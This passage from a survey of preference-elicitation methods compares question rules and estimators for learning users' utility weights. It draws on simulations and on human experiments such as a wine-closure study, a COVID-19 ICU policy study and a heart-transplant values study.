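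The theorem removes most of this difference for choice questions. The system can score each pair as a shortlist instead of as a question, by taking the value of the better option under each sampled weight vector and averaging. That also takes about half a billion steps. The system can reduce the computation further by building the shortlist one option at a time. Because extra options have diminishing returns, a standard result guarantees that this greedy method achieves at least 63% of the best possible value when answers are error-free. With the three flats, it would start with B and add A, for a value of 0.68 out of a possible 0.75. The system can then replace each option with the one it would recommend if the user chose that option. Here, this changes B to C and produces the best pair. If the user's answers have logistic errors, such a replacement can make a question slightly worse.

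With millions of options, neither rule can score every pair. Vendrov and colleagues let the options' attributes vary continuously, improve a question about imaginary options step by step, and then replace those options with the nearest real ones. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) does something similar for information gain, optimising the comparison directly instead of scoring a list of candidates. Computing time is therefore a good reason to prefer information gain for some kinds of question, but for choices between whole options it is a weaker reason than it was before the theorem.

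### When the options change

A better defence of learning the weights is that accurate weights remain useful when the options change. Zilberstein and colleagues, who wanted weights for designing transplant policies, point out that a regret bound for one set of options does not generally carry over to another.

Suppose the user prefers D to A, so w is at most 0.8. Between these two flats, recommending D has zero regret. If D is then rented to someone else and C comes on the market, the system would recommend C over A, and a user with w = 0.8 would lose 0.6. If the system had instead halved the range of w three times, it would know w to within 0.0625 of the midpoint. It could then recommend the best flat for that midpoint from any list, and the user would lose at most 0.125, as long as all the flats score between 0 and 1 on both criteria.

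The same holds with any number of attributes. If the estimated weights are within a distance ε of the true ones, and the system recommends x when y is the best option, the user loses at most

ε × (distance between x and y).

Accurate weights can also be averaged across people. If each person's estimated weights are within ε of their true weights, the average estimate is within ε of the true average. Zilberstein and colleagues needed this average to design a single policy for everyone, and they could not have computed it from separate recommendations to each person, however good.

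Zilberstein and colleagues also show that the two aims merge if the list of options is long enough. Suppose that every possible combination of nonnegative scores is available, as long as the list of scores has length 1 as a vector, and that the weight vector u also has length 1. The best option for the user is then the one whose scores equal the weights, and its utility is 1. If the system recommends the option whose scores equal its own estimate û, the regret is

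1 − û·u = ½ × (distance between û and u)².

A regret of at most ε²/2 over this list therefore guarantees weights within ε of the truth. For ε = 0.05, that is a regret of at most 0.00125. Having low regret on every possible list is equivalent to knowing the weights, but regret on a short list can be low even when the estimated weights are far from the truth.

How far this argument favours information gain depends on whether the system can ask again. In the example with three flats, it could wait until C appears and then ask the user to compare A with C. The user would then answer two questions instead of three and be certain to get the best flat both times. Learning the weights in advance makes more sense when the user will not be available later, or when decisions are too frequent to ask about each one. De Lima and Yang describe an interviewer who has no particular decision in mind. The value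 of information is then undefined, and it can also be hard to say which unknown an information measure should be about.

A designer may not know exactly which list of options the system will face, but have some idea of which options are likely to appear. Boutilier notes that the sequential model extends easily to a set of possible decision problems. The one-step rule does too, if the system averages the value of a question over the lists it may face. Suppose it will have to choose either between A and D or between A and C, with equal probability. Asking whether w is above 0.5 is worth 0 for the first list and 0.25 for the second, or 0.125 on average. Asking whether w is above 0.8 is worth 0.02 and 0.16, or 0.09 on average. Adding the second list therefore makes the 0.5 question, which yields a full bit, the better one for the recommendation as well.

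## What simulations with artificial users show

Simulations let researchers test a method on thousands of users with known weights at almost no cost. But the researchers also choose the formula that generates the answers, often the same one the tested method assumes. A Bayesian method may then be tested on users whose errors follow its own response model and whose weights come from its own prior, while real users may not fit either assumption.

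It can also be hard to tell why a method did well. Most methods combine a belief, a question rule and an estimator, which turns the collected answers into weights. If two methods differ in all three, comparing them cannot show which part caused the better result. One remedy is to run the same set of estimators on the answers collected under each question rule.

### Six question rules and four estimators

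Toubia and colleagues simulated artificial users in their 2007 study. The products had four features with four levels each, and every user answered eight choice questions. They drew the users' weights from normal distributions, varying how accurately users answered and how much they differed from each other. Accurate users had average weights three times as large as inaccurate ones, which makes logistic errors rarer. The variance between users was three times as large in the varied groups as in the similar ones. Each of the four combinations had ten sets of 100 users.

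Two of the six question rules used fixed questionnaires. The orthogonal design varies the features independently, while the tuned design adjusts the questions so that the options are about equally attractive to the average user. The other four rules were random questions and three versions of the polyhedral method: the original, one that allows for errors, and one that allows for errors and starts from an informative prior. The table gives the errors in the weights estimated by hierarchical Bayes. An error of 0.5 is half the size of the average weight.

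| Question rule | Inaccurate, similar | Inaccurate, varied | Accurate, similar | Accurate, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.645 | 0.669 | 0.489 | 0.583 |
| Orthogonal design | 0.604 | 0.644 | 0.450 | 0.562 |
| Tuned design | 0.597 | 0.610 | 0.404 | 0.514 |
| Original polyhedral | 0.630 | 0.599 | 0.441 | 0.497 |
| Polyhedral, allowing for errors | 0.612 | 0.586 | 0.438 | 0.487 |
| Polyhedral, errors and prior | 0.595 | 0.584 | 0.392 | 0.448 |

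Adapting the questions to each person helped most when people differed. At both levels of accuracy, the original polyhedral method had a lower error than the tuned design when users varied, and a higher error when they were similar. The tuned design gave everyone questions designed for the average person, and there is little to adapt to when everyone is close to that average.

The three polyhedral rows show how the belief used to choose questions affects the estimates. Allowing for errors in the answers reduced the estimation error by 1 to 3%. Adding the prior reduced it by a further 8% for accurate, varied users and 11% for accurate, similar ones, but by less than 3% for the inaccurate groups. That prior approximated the distribution from which the simulator drew the weights. The tuned design and the assumed error rate also relied on the true population averages, as if a pretest had measured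 them perfectly. A real study would have to estimate all of this from a pretest, so its gains should be smaller.

The choice of estimator mattered at least as much as the choice of questions. The next table covers the accurate, varied users. The analytic centre is the original polyhedral estimator, which treats every answer as correct.

| Question rule | Analytic centre | Analytic centre, allowing for errors | Analytic centre, errors and prior | Hierarchical Bayes |
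|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.887 | 0.850 | 0.662 | 0.583 |
| Orthogonal design | 0.939 | 0.729 | 0.586 | 0.562 |
| Tuned design | 1.026 | 0.785 | 0.613 | 0.514 |
| Original polyhedral | 0.680 | 0.613 | 0.528 | 0.497 |
| Polyhedral, allowing for errors | 0.665 | 0.620 | 0.521 | 0.487 |
| Polyhedral, errors and prior | 0.633 | 0.611 | 0.476 | 0.448 |

The polyhedral questions are clearly better than random questions when both are used with the same estimator, whichever estimator it is. A researcher who compared only the original polyhedral method with its own estimator (error 0.680) and random questions with hierarchical Bayes (error 0.583) might have concluded that random questions were better.

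Changing the estimator can change which of two question rules does better. The tuned design did worse than random questions when utilities were estimated with the analytic centre, but better with hierarchical Bayes. A likely reason is that the tuned design asks about options of similar utility, where users simulated with a logistic choice model err most often. Unlike the analytic centre, hierarchical Bayes can discount doubtful answers.

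Better questions and a better estimator also partly substitute for each other, so a researcher who already uses a good estimator has less to gain from better questions. Switching from random questions to the best polyhedral ones reduced the error by 0.254 when the estimator was the analytic centre, but by only 0.135 when it was hierarchical Bayes.

Hierarchical Bayes was significantly better than every version of the analytic centre in three of the four groups. With inaccurate, similar users, it tied with the version that had both an error model and a prior, at 0.595 to 0.596. Some of hierarchical Bayes's success came from the simulator, which drew weights from a normal distribution, as the method assumes. The polyhedral error model was at a disadvantage because it assumes a constant error rate, while the artificial users made logistic errors.

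### The ellipsoidal method with its own and with shared estimators

Sauré and Vielma compared their ellipsoidal method with the original polyhedral method, its error-tolerant version from 2007, and the method of Bertsimas and O'Hair, which allows a fixed share of reversed answers. They again combined two levels of accuracy with two levels of variety, making four groups of 100 users. Each user had 12 weights and answered 16 comparison questions.

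At first each method used its own estimator. Sauré and Vielma then gave the questions and answers from all four methods to the same Bayesian estimator, which had the correct prior. The table shows how many of 100 further choices the estimates predicted correctly after 16 questions.

| Users | Ellipsoidal, own estimator | Polyhedral, own estimator | Ellipsoidal, Bayesian estimator | Polyhedral, Bayesian estimator |
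|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate, similar | 83% | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Inaccurate, varied | 82% | 74% | 82% | 76% |
| Accurate, similar | 89% | 83% | 89% | 86% |
| Accurate, varied | 87% | 84% | 87% | 84% |

With similar users, half of the ellipsoidal method's apparent lead came from its estimator. With varied users, most or all of the lead remained when both methods used the Bayesian estimator, so that part came from the ellipsoidal method's questions.

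The remaining lead is large enough to shorten a questionnaire. With similar users and the Bayesian estimator, eight ellipsoidal questions predicted choices slightly better than sixteen polyhedral ones (80% versus 78% for inaccurate users, and 87% versus 86% for accurate ones). With varied users, the eight ellipsoidal questions did slightly worse.

More answers can make estimates worse if the estimator handles errors badly. When the artificial users answered inaccurately and had similar preferences, the error of the error-tolerant polyhedral method's own estimates rose from 0.91 after four questions to 1.00 after sixteen. With the same answers, the Bayesian estimator's error fell from 0.87 to 0.81, so the later answers did contain information that the polyhedral method's own estimator did not extract.

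The best estimator also depends on what the estimates are for. Marketing researchers often want to predict market shares, the fractions of all users who would choose each product. After four questions, the polyhedral method's own estimates missed these shares by 0.03 to 0.07 on average, depending on the group. The Bayesian estimator predicted individual choices better from the same answers but missed the shares by 0.11 to 0.19. This is probably because Bayesian estimates based on few answers lie close to the population mean, which makes the estimated population too uniform. Errors in the polyhedral estimates may partly cancel out when the researcher adds up everyone's choices. The polyhedral method therefore predicted shares better than the ellipsoidal method when each used its own estimator, but slightly worse when both used the Bayesian estimator.

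The comparison has no random or fixed questionnaire, so it cannot show how much any of the four methods gains by adapting its questions. The simulated users' weights and answers also came from the normal prior and logistic model that the ellipsoidal method assumes.

Sauré and Vielma relaxed one of these assumptions by testing a misplaced prior, but only for inaccurate, varied users. Hierarchical estimates partly corrected the prior's misplaced mean and also changed which questions were best, judged by the errors in the estimated weights.

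| Estimator | Question rule | After 4 questions | After 8 | After 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual Bayes | Ellipsoidal | 1.02 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Individual Bayes | Polyhedral | 1.06 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Individual Bayes | Polyhedral, allowing for errors | 1.05 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Hierarchical Bayes | Ellipsoidal | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Hierarchical Bayes | Polyhedral | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Hierarchical Bayes | Polyhedral, allowing for errors | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

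With individual estimates, the ellipsoidal questions were best throughout. With hierarchical estimates, both kinds of polyhedral questions were better after four and eight answers, and the ellipsoidal questions were better only by the sixteenth. The ellipsoidal method is therefore hardest to justify when the questionnaire is short, the prior is doubtful, and the estimation is hierarchical. Simulations with more populations would be needed to know how general this reversal is.

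### Perpendicular cuts on error-free users

When users make no errors, a researcher can compare question rules without choosing an estimator, by measuring the feasible set that remains after the answers. Wei, Liu and Xu did this in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*. Their method makes its cuts in perpendicular groups. They describe it as comparable to the classical polyhedral method on linear utility, though it did somewhat better than that in their main test.

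In one simulation, 100 artificial customers each answered 30 comparisons, without error, between wireless headsets described by price and three other attributes. With the new method, the greatest distance between any two remaining weight vectors fell by the same amount for all 100 customers, while the classical method's progress varied between customers from about the fifth question to the twentieth. The largest loss over the feasible set was also generally smaller with the new method, except after the fourth question.

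The researchers also measured how many questions it took to learn whether the customer liked or disliked more of each attribute. The centre of the feasible set gave all four weights the right sign after two questions. Every weight vector left in the set had the right signs after about ten questions, roughly a quarter of the 39 needed for the theorem's worst-case guarantee.

In a pricing exercise, a firm had to set the highest price at which the customer would certainly prefer its new headset to a competitor's. The new method generally came closer to the ideal price after the same number of questions, and its results varied less between customers.

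However, the customers were very alike. Wei, Liu and Xu drew three of the four weights from normal distributions with means of −0.7, 0.7 and 0.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The test therefore provides little evidence about customers with other tastes and none about customers who make mistakes.

### A set and a distribution when a quarter of answers are wrong

Bourdache and colleagues compared Bayesian and set-based beliefs on a knapsack problem. The system had to choose from 100 items, which had different values on five criteria, and learn how much the user cared about each criterion. There were about 2⁹⁹ possible packings. They generated 50 versions of the problem and scored each recommendation by its utility as a share of the best possible utility.

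The artificial users gave wrong answers to about 24% of the comparisons. From the sixth question on, the Bayesian method scored at least 0.95 in three quarters of the problems. The set-based method, which assumed that every answer was right, never scored above 0.94 and scored 0.9 or less in three quarters of the problems. It also stopped sooner, because wrong answers shrink a feasible set just as fast as right ones.

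This failure is expected in theory, because if 24% of answers are wrong and errors are independent, only 19% of users would answer six questions without a mistake. The errors lowered the Bayesian method's average final score only slightly. It was at least 0.96 when 24% of answers were wrong, and at least 0.98 when 16% or none were wrong.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret. The simulated errors came from the same normal-noise model that the Bayesian method used to update its belief. Each user cared about only one of the five criteria, so the true weights always lay at a corner of the feasible set. The researchers chose such users because the initial recommendation is bad for them. The two methods also differed in their questions and recommendations as well as their beliefs. A fairer test of the beliefs alone would give both methods the same answers, and a fairer test of the set-based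 approach would include one of the versions that tolerate mistakes.

### How soon the recommendation is right

Studies of conjoint methods mostly measure errors in the weights. Viappiani and Boutilier instead measured how much utility the user loses by choosing the recommended option. They used a university's database of 187 student flats with ten features each, a database of 506 houses, an artificial catalogue of 81 items, and random configuration problems with over 5,000 possible products on average. They averaged each test over 20 to 100 runs.

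In the set-based tests, users made no errors. When each question offered three student flats, minimax regret reached zero after about 35 questions on average, and actual loss after about 25. With five flats per question, the figures were about 20 and 10. So the system was usually recommending the best flat about ten questions before it could prove that flat was best, and a user who insists on proof has to answer those extra questions.

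The same tests show that choosing the options in a question as a set matters a great deal. A simple alternative, which offered the three flats with the lowest individual maximum regret, reduced minimax regret no faster than random questions for the first 35 questions and needed about 50 to reach zero. The flats it recommended were in fact fairly good, but the answers did little to prove that they were.

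Exact one-step optimisation did not always give the best results over a series of questions. In the artificial catalogue, the rule that exactly minimises the maximum regret of the displayed pair fell behind a faster approximation after about 20 questions. In the configuration problems, it led for the first 30 questions before the approximations overtook it. Viappiani and Boutilier suspect that the catalogue, which contained every combination of features, produced many ties that the exact rule could not break sensibly. The results are also consistent with the general weakness of a myopic rule, which chooses each question without planning for later ones.

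In the Bayesian tests without errors, the system found the best student flat after about 10 to 15 comparisons. That is fewer than the 25 questions in the set-based test, although a choice among three flats can reveal more than a comparison of two. This suggests that averaging over the possible weights finds the best option sooner than guarding against the worst of them, but Viappiani and Boutilier did not test the two frameworks against each other, and they gave the Bayesian system the exact distribution from which they drew the users.

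Further Bayesian tests added logistic errors to the simulated users' choices, with three flats per question. Choosing the set greedily, one flat at a time, led to the best flat after about 5 questions with γ = 20 and about 12 with γ = 5. Repeatedly replacing each option with the flat the system would recommend if the user chose that option took about 8 questions with γ = 20 and about 10 with γ = 5. With the houses, the greedy rule got stuck on a second-best house in a few of the noisier runs, while the replacement method did well.

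They call γ = 5 high noise, but it is fairly mild here. Good shortlists of flats were worth between 4 and 5.5 units of utility, and when two flats differ by one unit, a user with γ = 5 picks the worse one less than 1% of the time. Nearly all the errors therefore concerned flats of similar value. An inattentive user, who might err on any question, would be a harder test.

The simulations also show that the average utility lost to logistic errors is well below the theoretical limit. With γ = 10, the limit for a pair of options is 0.028, while the average loss was 0.009 over all pairs of student flats and 0.003 over all pairs of houses.

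Chajewska and colleagues simulated users with the utilities of 51 real women. The simulated answers were still error-free, but the utilities did not come from the normal distribution that the system assumed. This makes the good results reported earlier more convincing than similar results with invented utilities. The number of questions varied widely around the average. Under the looser stopping threshold, some cases took only 2 questions and at least one took 16.

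The study did not compare the expected value of information with any other rule for choosing questions. The system needed far fewer questions than the same group's earlier method, which treated elicitation as a classification problem, with similar or smaller losses. But the two methods differed in more than their questions. Because the database was small, the researchers also had to treat the utilities of different outcomes as independent and use the same utilities for women of every age.

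### Computing times

A question rule is practical only if people do not have to wait long for the next question. Viappiani and Boutilier timed their exact and approximate methods on the three databases. The table shows how many seconds the methods took to choose two options to display.

| Database | Regret, exact | Regret, current solution | Expected utility, exact | Expected utility, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
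| 81 catalogue items | 19.5 | 0.31 | 1.2 | 0.03 |
| 187 flats | 37.5 | 0.69 | 2.6 | 0.06 |
| 506 houses | 277 | 0.72 | 41 | 0.06 |

The exact methods are too slow for most conversations with a user, and they get slower as the set grows. In a configuration problem, the exact regret method took over 12 minutes to choose the best five products, while the approximation took 0.2 seconds. The approximations produced questions that were about as good, so there is little reason to wait for the exact answer.

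The Bayesian figures leave out the time for updating the belief. Reweighting the 50,000 sampled weight vectors took under a second, but every four to eight questions the system had to draw new ones, which took 30 to 60 seconds. In these tests, updating the belief took far longer than choosing the question. The ellipsoidal method avoids this delay.

Bourdache and colleagues' method took about 4 seconds between questions on the knapsack problem, despite the very large number of options. They saved time by grouping 100 sampled weight vectors into 20 clusters, and found that more clusters took longer without noticeably improving the recommendations. Toubia and colleagues allowed their error-tolerant method up to 10 seconds per question in the simulations, ten times the limit they set for real respondents.

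### Information gain and language models as users

None of the studies above tested expected information gain itself. The ellipsoidal method comes closest, because it minimises D-error, which is nearly equivalent to entropy for a normal distribution. It outperformed polyhedral questions when both used the same estimator, and this is indirect evidence for information gain when errors are logistic. The test by Golovin and colleagues, described earlier, gives more direct evidence, but its task was to identify which economic theory a subject followed, not to recommend anything.

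Recent work replaces the formula with a language model that plays the user. Choudhury and colleagues report that BED-LLM, which chooses questions by information gain, did substantially better than a language model simply prompted to ask questions, both in guessing games and in learning tastes in films. Bose and colleagues report that their Bayesian questioner, which learns how users want an assistant to answer, outperformed one trained by reinforcement learning. In both comparisons, the better system also kept an explicit belief about the user, which the simpler one lacked, so some of the advantage may come from that belief rather than from information gain.

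A language model acting as the user can give answers that no simple response model predicts, which makes the test less circular in one respect. But if the questioner is the same model, or learned from similar text, the two are likely to share assumptions about which tastes go together. The test can then be more circular in another respect, because the questioner's predictions may fit the simulated user better than they would fit a person.

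## What experiments with people show

Researchers cannot observe people's true weights, so they usually hold back some questions and check how well the estimates predict the answers. A few instead ask people which of two recommendations they prefer, or have them judge every option to see whether the system missed a better one.

People sometimes change their answer to the same question, so even a system that knew everyone's usual answers would make some wrong predictions. They do this often on hard questions and rarely on easy ones, so 80% accuracy on hard questions can be a better result than 90% on easy ones. The most useful evidence comes from studies that try two methods on the same people.

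### Corks and screw caps

The largest such study is the field test that Toubia and colleagues ran of their error-tolerant polyhedral method. A Californian maker of bottle closures and several US wineries wanted to know whether keen wine drinkers would accept screw caps. In late 2004, the researchers recruited 2,255 subscribers to wine newsletters in the United States, Australia and New Zealand. The wines in the questions differed in closure, type, region, kind of winery and price range, with four levels of each. Each person went through four stages:

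1. They rated the levels of each feature, which showed which level they liked least.
2. They answered 12 choice questions with four wines each. One question rule designed the first ten, and the last two were random.
3. After some unrelated questions to clear their memory, they answered another 12, the first ten of which came from a different rule.
4. After more unrelated tasks, they ranked six cases of wine. One person in 200 would win a case worth $100, and it would be the highest-ranked case still available, so people had a reason to rank honestly. Legal restrictions on alcohol prizes made the ranking hypothetical for Australians.

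The researchers used the answers to predict each person's ranking of the six cases and computed the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings. A perfect prediction has a correlation of 1, and random guesses average about 0. The first table compares four ways of estimating the weights from the same answers.

| Estimator | Australia | New Zealand | First US panel | Second US panel | Everyone |
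|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Bayes | 0.512 | 0.421 | 0.408 | 0.337 | 0.411 |
| Analytic centre | 0.453 | 0.426 | 0.365 | 0.243 | 0.350 |
| Analytic centre, allowing for errors | 0.465 | 0.420 | 0.353 | 0.279 | 0.366 |
| Analytic centre, with population prior | 0.475 | 0.434 | 0.389 | 0.245 | 0.361 |

Hierarchical Bayes predicted significantly better than the other three overall (p < 0.01, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur less than 1% of the time if the methods were equally good). New Zealand was an exception, with two versions of the analytic centre slightly ahead. Adding a population prior improved the analytic centre significantly (p < 0.01), but allowing for errors did not (p = 0.30).

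The second table compares the question rules, with results averaged over the four estimators. Each person saw questions from only two of the rules. One group got the original polyhedral method and an orthogonal design, and the other got the error-tolerant polyhedral method and a tuned design, which the researchers had based on a pretest of 66 people.

| Panel | Original polyhedral | Orthogonal design | Polyhedral, allowing for errors | Tuned design |
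|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.492 | 0.445 | 0.498 | 0.470 |
| New Zealand | 0.429 | 0.405 | 0.457 | 0.411 |
| Both together | 0.468 | 0.430 | 0.483 | 0.449 |
| First US panel | not tested | not tested | 0.373 | 0.385 |
| Second US panel | not tested | not tested | 0.282 | 0.270 |
| Both US panels | not tested | not tested | 0.300 | 0.293 |

Adapting the questions to each person seems to have helped in Australia and New Zealand, but the statistical evidence is borderline. The original polyhedral questions beat the orthogonal design with p < 0.07 over both panels and p < 0.05 in Australia alone. The error-tolerant questions beat the tuned design with p < 0.06 over all four panels, p < 0.02 outside the United States and p < 0.05 in New Zealand alone. Neither overall result meets the usual threshold of 0.05, and the single-panel results are weaker evidence than their p-values suggest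 because testing several panels makes a chance finding more likely. Toubia and colleagues conclude only that the methods "show promise".

The researchers also lost some control over who answered which questions. All the Americans ended up in the second group, so the study has no US results for the original polyhedral method or the orthogonal design. A programming error gave another 431 Australians the wrong pairs of rules. Of these, 227 got the two fixed designs, which did equally well. The other 204 got the two polyhedral methods, which provided the study's only test, on the same people, of whether allowing for errors leads to better polyhedral questions. The error-tolerant method did better, but not significantly.

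It is unclear why the advantage nearly vanished in the United States. Every rule predicted the American rankings less well, possibly because these panels answered less carefully. In the simulations, the tuned design did slightly better than the error-tolerant polyhedral method when users were inaccurate and similar to each other. But the panels came from different newsletters, and Toubia and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to nationality.

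The choice of estimator mattered more than the choice of questions. Switching from the analytic centre to hierarchical Bayes raised the average correlation by 0.061. Switching from the tuned design to error-tolerant polyhedral questions raised it by 0.034 in Australia and New Zealand and by 0.007 in the United States.

Even so, different questions could lead a company to different decisions. Based on the answers to the tuned questions, screw-cap wines with a $10 discount would take 44.3% of the premium market, compared with 39.8% based on the answers to the polyhedral questions (p < 0.03). The researchers also used each set of answers to design the most profitable line of ten screw-cap wines, and the two lines had only three wines in common. If the weights from the polyhedral questions were correct, the line based on them would earn 19.4% more than the other. This figure shows how much the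 choice of questions can matter, but it isn't evidence that the polyhedral questions were more accurate, because that line was designed to maximize profit under those same weights.

### Two other tests of adaptive questions

*Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation* (Toubia, Simester and colleagues, 2003) had earlier tested a polyhedral method on 330 people choosing laptop bags. According to *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues, 2023), participants answered some randomly chosen test questions and then picked their favourite from five random bags. The method predicted well, but its questions asked how much people preferred one bag to another. Such answers contain more information than simple choices, so the result does not carry over directly to questions that ask only which option someone prefers. The wine study was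 the first to test how well a polyhedral method based on choices predicts what people choose.

Abernethy and colleagues tested their regularised questionnaires in an online experiment with 500 people. The questionnaires outperformed existing ones in most cases, as they had in simulations. This result and the wine study suggest that adapting questions to each person can improve predictions for real people, though not in every setting.

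### Asking people which recommendation they prefer

The studies described so far mainly tested predictions, but Johnston and colleagues tested recommendations directly. They used the method of Vayanos and colleagues, who had compared it with other methods only on simulated users. That paper's housing application drew its candidate policies from historical records, but its performance tests used synthetic data.

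The method keeps a set of weights but tolerates some error. After each answer that prefers x to y, it requires only that

w·(x − y) ≥ −ε,

where each answer has its own error ε ≥ 0 and the errors so far may add up to at most Γ. For k answers, Johnston and colleagues set

Γ = 2σ√k erf⁻¹(2p − 1),

where σ is the assumed size of a typical error, p is the desired probability that the errors stay within the limit, and erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, a standard function in statistics. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.9, the limit is 0.18 after one answer and 0.57 after ten. In the flats example, a user with w = 0.45 who wrongly prefers A to C makes an error of 0.1, so the true weight stays in the set. A user with w = 0.1 who gives the same answer makes an error of 0.8, and the set excludes the true weight. Unlike the mixtures of Toubia and colleagues, the set does not split into a growing number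 of polyhedra.

The options were 25 policies for deciding which COVID-19 patients should get an intensive care bed. Johnston and colleagues simulated each policy's results using British data, and showed participants 14 outcomes per policy, such as the number of life-years saved and the chance of survival in each of six age groups. Each participant answered ten questions chosen by the method and ten random ones, in either order, with three short puzzles in between. The system then recommended one policy from each set of answers, using maximin utility both times so that only the questions differed. Finally, the participant chose between the two recommended policies.

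Of the 193 people in the final sample, 94 preferred the policy based on the chosen questions, 61 preferred the one based on random questions, and 38 were indifferent, in some cases because the two policies were the same. Among those with a preference, 61% favored the policy based on the chosen questions, and a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The chosen questions also led to a higher guaranteed utility, averaging 0.60 compared with 0.52 for random questions. But users would not notice a better guarantee, so their preferences are the stronger evidence.

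The participants were online workers asked to imagine they were hospital staff in May 2020. They spent an average of 6.5 minutes on the whole questionnaire, or under 19 seconds per comparison of two policies with 14 outcomes each. The researchers had already removed people who answered very fast, and the advantage remained significant under stricter limits. The experiment also cannot show whether either recommendation was the person's favourite among the 25.

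A study of student housing comes closer to answering that. In *Assessing regret-based preference elicitation with the UTPREF recommendation system*, Braziunas and Boutilier (2010) had 40 people use a program that asked questions and recommended rental flats by minimax regret. The participants also went through all 100 flats in the database, stated their preferences, and compared the flats the program rated highly with those at the top of their own full listing. This design can reveal a good flat that the program missed, but it requires a lot of work from each participant. Johnston and colleagues count it among the studies that validated their methods with real users. Because the benchmark was each user's own judgement, the study tests whether minimax regret finds good flats, but it doesn't test whether a Bayesian system would find better ones.

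### Do people find informative questions easier?

In theory, information gain should lead to easier questions than volume removal does. Bıyık and colleagues tested this on people. Fifteen people answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm reaching past obstacles. In each experiment, people saw 15 pairs of movements chosen by each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had chosen each pair.

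After every question, participants rated from 1 to 7 how easy it had been. They rated the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal also produced several pairs that people could not tell apart, while information gain avoided them. This difference was significant for the car and the tossing robot.

For the car and the tossing robot, the researchers then computed the best movement from the weights learned under each rule and asked people to compare the two movements. People preferred the one learned from information-gain questions (p < 0.05 in both tasks), so the easier questions also led to better results than volume removal did.

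Volume removal is a weak baseline, however. In the simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, information gain led to far fewer wrong answers than volume removal but only slightly fewer than random questions. The experiments with people did not include random questions or any rule that chooses questions to improve the final recommendation. Participants also ranked the features before they started, to help them answer consistently, which a typical user would not do.

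Zhang and colleagues used information gain to find out which vibrations people like in a game controller. The vibrations varied in intensity, rhythm, the balance between two motors and the length of each pulse. Thirteen people each made 40 comparisons, which took just under 13 minutes on average, or 19 seconds per comparison. They rated the workload at an average of 3.7 on a scale from 0 to 20, and effort was the highest component at 7.7. They rated their satisfaction with the recommended vibration at 6.5 out of 7.

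The learned preferences correctly predicted 48 of 52 answers (92.3%) to four further comparisons per person, but most of these comparisons were easy. One compared the vibration the system ranked best with the one it ranked worst in a small sample. Two compared the best with a middling one, with the positions swapped the second time. The last compared two very different vibrations with clearly different predicted utilities.

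Participants then tuned the vibrations by hand until they had made the one they liked best. On average, the system rated this vibration higher than 81% of all possible ones. That is well above chance, but the system still rated almost a fifth of the possible vibrations higher. Either the system had not learned the details of people's tastes or people had not found their own favourites.

All 13 people answered questions chosen by information gain, so the study cannot show whether another rule would have needed fewer questions. Zhang and colleagues discuss an alternative that chooses the pair whose better option has the highest expected utility. Viappiani and Boutilier judge a shortlist the same way. On an artificial problem with several good regions, the alternative concentrated on one of them, while information gain explored more widely. Zhang and colleagues suggest starting with information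 gain and switching to the alternative to refine the recommendation, but they did not test this with people.

### Values for heart transplants

The transplant study by Zilberstein and colleagues had real participants, but the researchers used 20 random sets of six weights instead when they compared their method with minimax regret. Their method first asks up to 30 questions that cut the feasible set through its analytic centre. If the set is still too wide, it asks the user to rank a sample of outcomes and rules out others that cannot be the best. It needed fewer questions than minimax regret to estimate the weights. Because the task was to learn the weights accurately, the result is weak evidence about minimax regret in its usual role of making a good recommendation early.

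The 26 participants came from academic communities. The learned weights predicted 75.8% of their answers to ten further random comparisons, counting "too close to call" as a claim that the two outcomes are exactly equal. Excluding those answers gives the 80% reported earlier. The study left out people who quit, so these results describe only those patient enough to finish.

Zilberstein and colleagues also tested whether language models could predict the answers better than a linear utility. For the thirteen participants who had explained some of their choices in writing, the linear utility predicted 82.3% of the answers. Language models that read the person's answers and explanations predicted 65 to 73%, and at most 79% when also given the learned weights. The best language model predicted only four fewer of the 130 answers than the linear utility, so the test gives little reason to prefer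 either. It does suggest that a weighted sum misses less of people's reasoning than one might expect of such a simple model.

The researchers then averaged the participants' weights. Life-years gained per donor heart had the largest average, 0.37, followed by survival on the waiting list at 0.28. The distance a heart travels averaged only 0.04. The researchers trained an allocation policy to maximise the utility defined by these averages and tested it in a simulation based on patient records from 2019. Its utility was 0.441, compared with 0.308 for the current US policy and 0.466 for the best allocation possible with perfect foresight. A real allocation policy would need the values of more than 26 people.

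### Where people agree with the theory

In the wine study, hierarchical Bayes was the best estimator overall, as it had been in simulations. People found questions chosen by information gain easier than those chosen by volume removal, which the formulas imply if people are more likely to make errors when the options are similar.

Adding an error model to the analytic centre cut the estimation error by as much as 23% in the simulations but made no significant difference overall in the wine study. The difference in measures between the simulations and the wine study may explain part of this contrast, because an estimate can come closer to the true weights without changing how it ranks six wines.

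The pretest may also help explain why polyhedral questions outperformed the tuned design in Australia and New Zealand. The simulated tuned design used the exact population averages, while the real one relied on 66 pretest respondents. The error-tolerant polyhedral method needed the pretest only to set its error rate, which has little effect on its accuracy. Imperfect pretests may therefore hurt tuned designs more than adaptive ones.

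Experiments with people cannot confirm the regret guarantee, because checking whether a user's loss stays below the bound would require knowing the user's true weights. Experiments can test whether people are happier with one recommendation than another, but none of these studies compared the two frameworks that way. The wine study came closest, applying a set-based estimator and hierarchical Bayes to the same answers. But it measured how well they predicted rankings, and hierarchical Bayes had the advantage of also learning from other people's answers.

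The missing experiment would be fairly simple. A system could ask each person one series of questions, make one recommendation by minimax regret and another by expected utility, and let the person choose between them, as in the COVID-19 study. If the true split were only 55% to 45%, researchers would need about 780 people with a preference to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance threshold. If a fifth of participants had no preference, as in the COVID-19 study, researchers would have to recruit nearly 1,000.

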